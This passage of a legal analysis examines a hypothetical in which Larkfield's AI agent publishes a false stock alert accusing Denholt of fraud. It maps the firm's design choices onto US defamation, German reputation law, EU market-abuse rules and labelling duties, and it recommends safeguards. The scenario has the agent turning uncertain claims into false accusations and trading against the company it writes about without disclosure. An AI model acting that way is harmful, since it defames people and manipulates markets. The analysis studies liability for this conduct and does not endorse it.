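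The word "decisive" in the instruction bears on both attribution and fault. A model that follows it will tend to turn "may be" into "is", which is a predictable error. German readers are also more likely to see a confident verdict as Larkfield's own judgement than a cautious summary. Confidence in this assessment is only moderate, because a court might find the word harmless. It would help to know whether Larkfield compared the alerts with and without the instruction.

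*Ranking goal.* Ranking can raise the error rate of published alerts without changing their text. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 alerts a week, of which 100 accuse a company of wrongdoing. If 10% of the accusations and 1% of the other drafts are false, 19 drafts are false, or 1.9%. Suppose the agent then publishes only 100 alerts, and 60 of them are accusations because accusations attract clicks. About 6.4% of the published alerts will be false. A firm that tested only its drafts would underestimate its published error rate by more than two-thirds.

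This probably bears on fault. Denholt could also attack the ranking goal as a harmful design. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Minnesota trial court let the state continue its lawsuit over how TikTok's features "are designed to facilitate known harm". But that preliminary ruling was expressly about features, not specific content, and Denholt's complaint is about one sentence. In media law, the ranking goal helps show that Larkfield controls what appears and in what order, and so has editorial responsibility.

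*No release review.* Larkfield is still the speaker, and the maker of the statement under US securities law, whether or not anyone reads the alert before release. The lack of review matters when deciding whether Larkfield was at fault. Having a person read only the accusations would take modest effort, so a negligence argument is fairly strong. If an American court treated Denholt as a public figure, though, the lack of review would help Larkfield with the first alert, because nobody there read it and so nobody doubted it. The subscriber who sold would have similar trouble proving scienter, but might claim for negligent misrepresentation if the contract allows it. It is fairly clear that Larkfield must label its unreviewed alerts in the EU.

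*Permission to trade.* This choice may be the most dangerous one, even though it does not affect the wording of the alert. Under Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, it is manipulation to take a position in a share, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. "Get out now" is an opinion, and the rule does not require it to be false, so Larkfield could break the rule with an accurate alert.

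Other parts of the regulation make Larkfield's position worse. Annex I of the original text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), lists spreading false information shortly before or after trading as an indicator of manipulation. Article 20 requires anyone who publishes investment recommendations to disclose their interests and take reasonable care to present the recommendations objectively. Regulators normally take press freedom into account, but Article 21 makes an exception when the publisher profits from the information, and it sets no minimum profit. Regulators can also order a corrective statement, which Denholt may value more than a fine.

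The trades are clearly Larkfield's, since it gave the agent the account. It is much less clear whether any employee is responsible. The regulation can extend to people who "participate in the decision" to act for a company, but Larkfield's staff decided only that the agent could trade, not that it should bet against Denholt. American authorities would have to prove scienter or use a rule that requires less.

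*Complaint handling.* The complaint gives Larkfield notice of a specific falsehood before the second alert, though it does not change whose statement the alert is. In Germany, that notice would satisfy even a court that required notice before any duty to check arose. In the United States, the second alert is a new publication after a warning, but to prove actual malice, Denholt would still have to show that the complaint reached the people responsible for the alerts. Adams lists suspecting an error but refusing to acknowledge it among the evidence of actual malice that courts have accepted. If the form fed an inbox that only software read, it is uncertain whether the complaint would count as such evidence.

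### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that a forum user had written "Denholt is under investigation for accounting fraud" and the alert quoted the post word for word. Section 230 would then probably defeat Denholt's American defamation claim over both alerts, because a complaint does not end the protection. Section 230 would not cover "Get out now" or a headline that the model wrote.

In Germany, a clearly marked quotation is less likely to count as Larkfield's own statement. SKW Schwarz points out that in the Berlin case, each statement in the overview had a link to a matching search result. If the quotation isn't treated as its own statement, Larkfield might have to act only after a complaint. It couldn't rely on the light duty that applies to search engines, since people can use the internet without its alerts. Even if the EU's hosting exemption covered the alert, a court could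 still order Larkfield to stop, because the exemption doesn't prevent such orders.

The quotation hardly helps under the Market Abuse Regulation, which also covers spreading rumours, and it does not remove the undisclosed trading position.

If an *editor approves each alert*, the alert is still Larkfield's statement. A proper check of the sources would probably have caught this error, and would let Larkfield omit the EU label if it also named who held editorial responsibility. Clicking "approve" without a proper check would do neither. Plaintiffs could also use the editor's doubts to help prove actual malice or scienter. Larkfield should still prefer the review because it reduces false alerts.

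When a *customer writes the instruction*, Larkfield's position depends on what the customer writes. A request for decisive alerts about pump makers changes little, because the model still invents the investigation. If the customer dictates the accusation, the customer has supplied the falsehood, and Larkfield has a good Section 230 defence unless its software adds to the accusation. A German court would also ask whether readers could tell that the accusation came from a customer. A customer who knew the accusation was false and wanted to profit from the fall in the share price could be liable for securities fraud. If the alert went only to that customer, Larkfield would not need the EU label for published text, and Denholt would probably suffer little harm.

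Finally, suppose the *developer knew of the error pattern* because its tests showed that the model turned questions about investigations into statements 8% of the time. Larkfield still published the alert. If the developer had warned its customers, Larkfield would look more careless for using the model without a check. If it had not warned them, Larkfield would have a better defence to negligence and a better claim for contribution, subject to their contract. California's AB 316 would let Larkfield blame the developer but not the model.

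Denholt's own claim against the developer is weak because Denholt would have to show that the developer either published the alert or owed Denholt a duty to prevent purely financial loss. An 8% error rate for one type of accusation, with an affordable fix, would support a stronger negligence argument than the general knowledge of errors in *Walters*, but it would not prove either point.

### Choices against bodies of law

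The table returns to the original facts. Product liability has no column because every entry for Denholt would be "none".

| Choice | US defamation | German reputation law | Securities and market-abuse law | Editorial responsibility and labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts as sources | Fault | Makes the claim harder to prove | Fault | Attribution, as part of selection |
| Light fine-tuning | Fault, if a test would have shown the error | Little | Fault, weakly | None |
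| "Decisive" instruction | Fault | Attribution | Fault, and encourages recommendations | None |
| Ranking by clicks | Fault | Little | Fault | Attribution, as control over selection and order |
| No release review | Supports negligence, hinders proof of actual malice | Little | Hinders proof of scienter, supports "ought to have known" | Label required |
| Permission to trade | Little | None | Attribution of the trades, and an undisclosed conflict even if the alert is true | None |
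| Complaint handling | Fault for the second alert | Breach of any duty to check after notice | Fault for the second alert | Little |

### Records and checks

No precautions would fully protect Larkfield, since a German court can order it to remove a false statement no matter how careful it was. But some precautions affect more of the table than others.

The easiest step is to stop the agent from trading in companies it writes about, which removes the conflict of interest. Next, Larkfield could have software hold any alert that mentions an investigation unless an official notice or filing supports it, and have a person read the held alerts. Larkfield should measure errors in published alerts as well as in drafts.

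For each alert, Larkfield would want to keep the source text, instructions, model version, output, ranking score and any related trades. FINRA suggests that brokers keep similar records, though Larkfield is not a broker. These records could also hurt Larkfield. Denholt's best evidence would be a log showing that 10% of accusations were false and that nobody did anything about it.

Complaints should go to somebody who can change the pipeline. That person needs to correct the first alert, block the claim in other wordings and deal with the source material that led to it. In Germany, these steps may not prevent a court order. Google's overviews had begun to include a warning not to confuse the Munich publisher with a dubious business, but LG München I still granted an order, partly because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared. Larkfield could sign one,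 but it would risk having to pay the penalty unless it could reliably stop the model from repeating the claim.

The developer should record what its tests showed, when it learned of the pattern and what it told customers. A customer who writes instructions should keep a copy of them, since the exact wording may determine who supplied the accusation.

Denholt also needs evidence. Because the alert may change before a court sees it, Denholt should save dated copies of the whole page and ask the customer who cancelled to confirm the reason in writing. Its complaint should quote the false sentence, attach its evidence and expressly ask for a correction, which Walters failed to do. Any sworn statement should cover every claim in the alert, since the Munich publisher lost on a claim that its statement left out.
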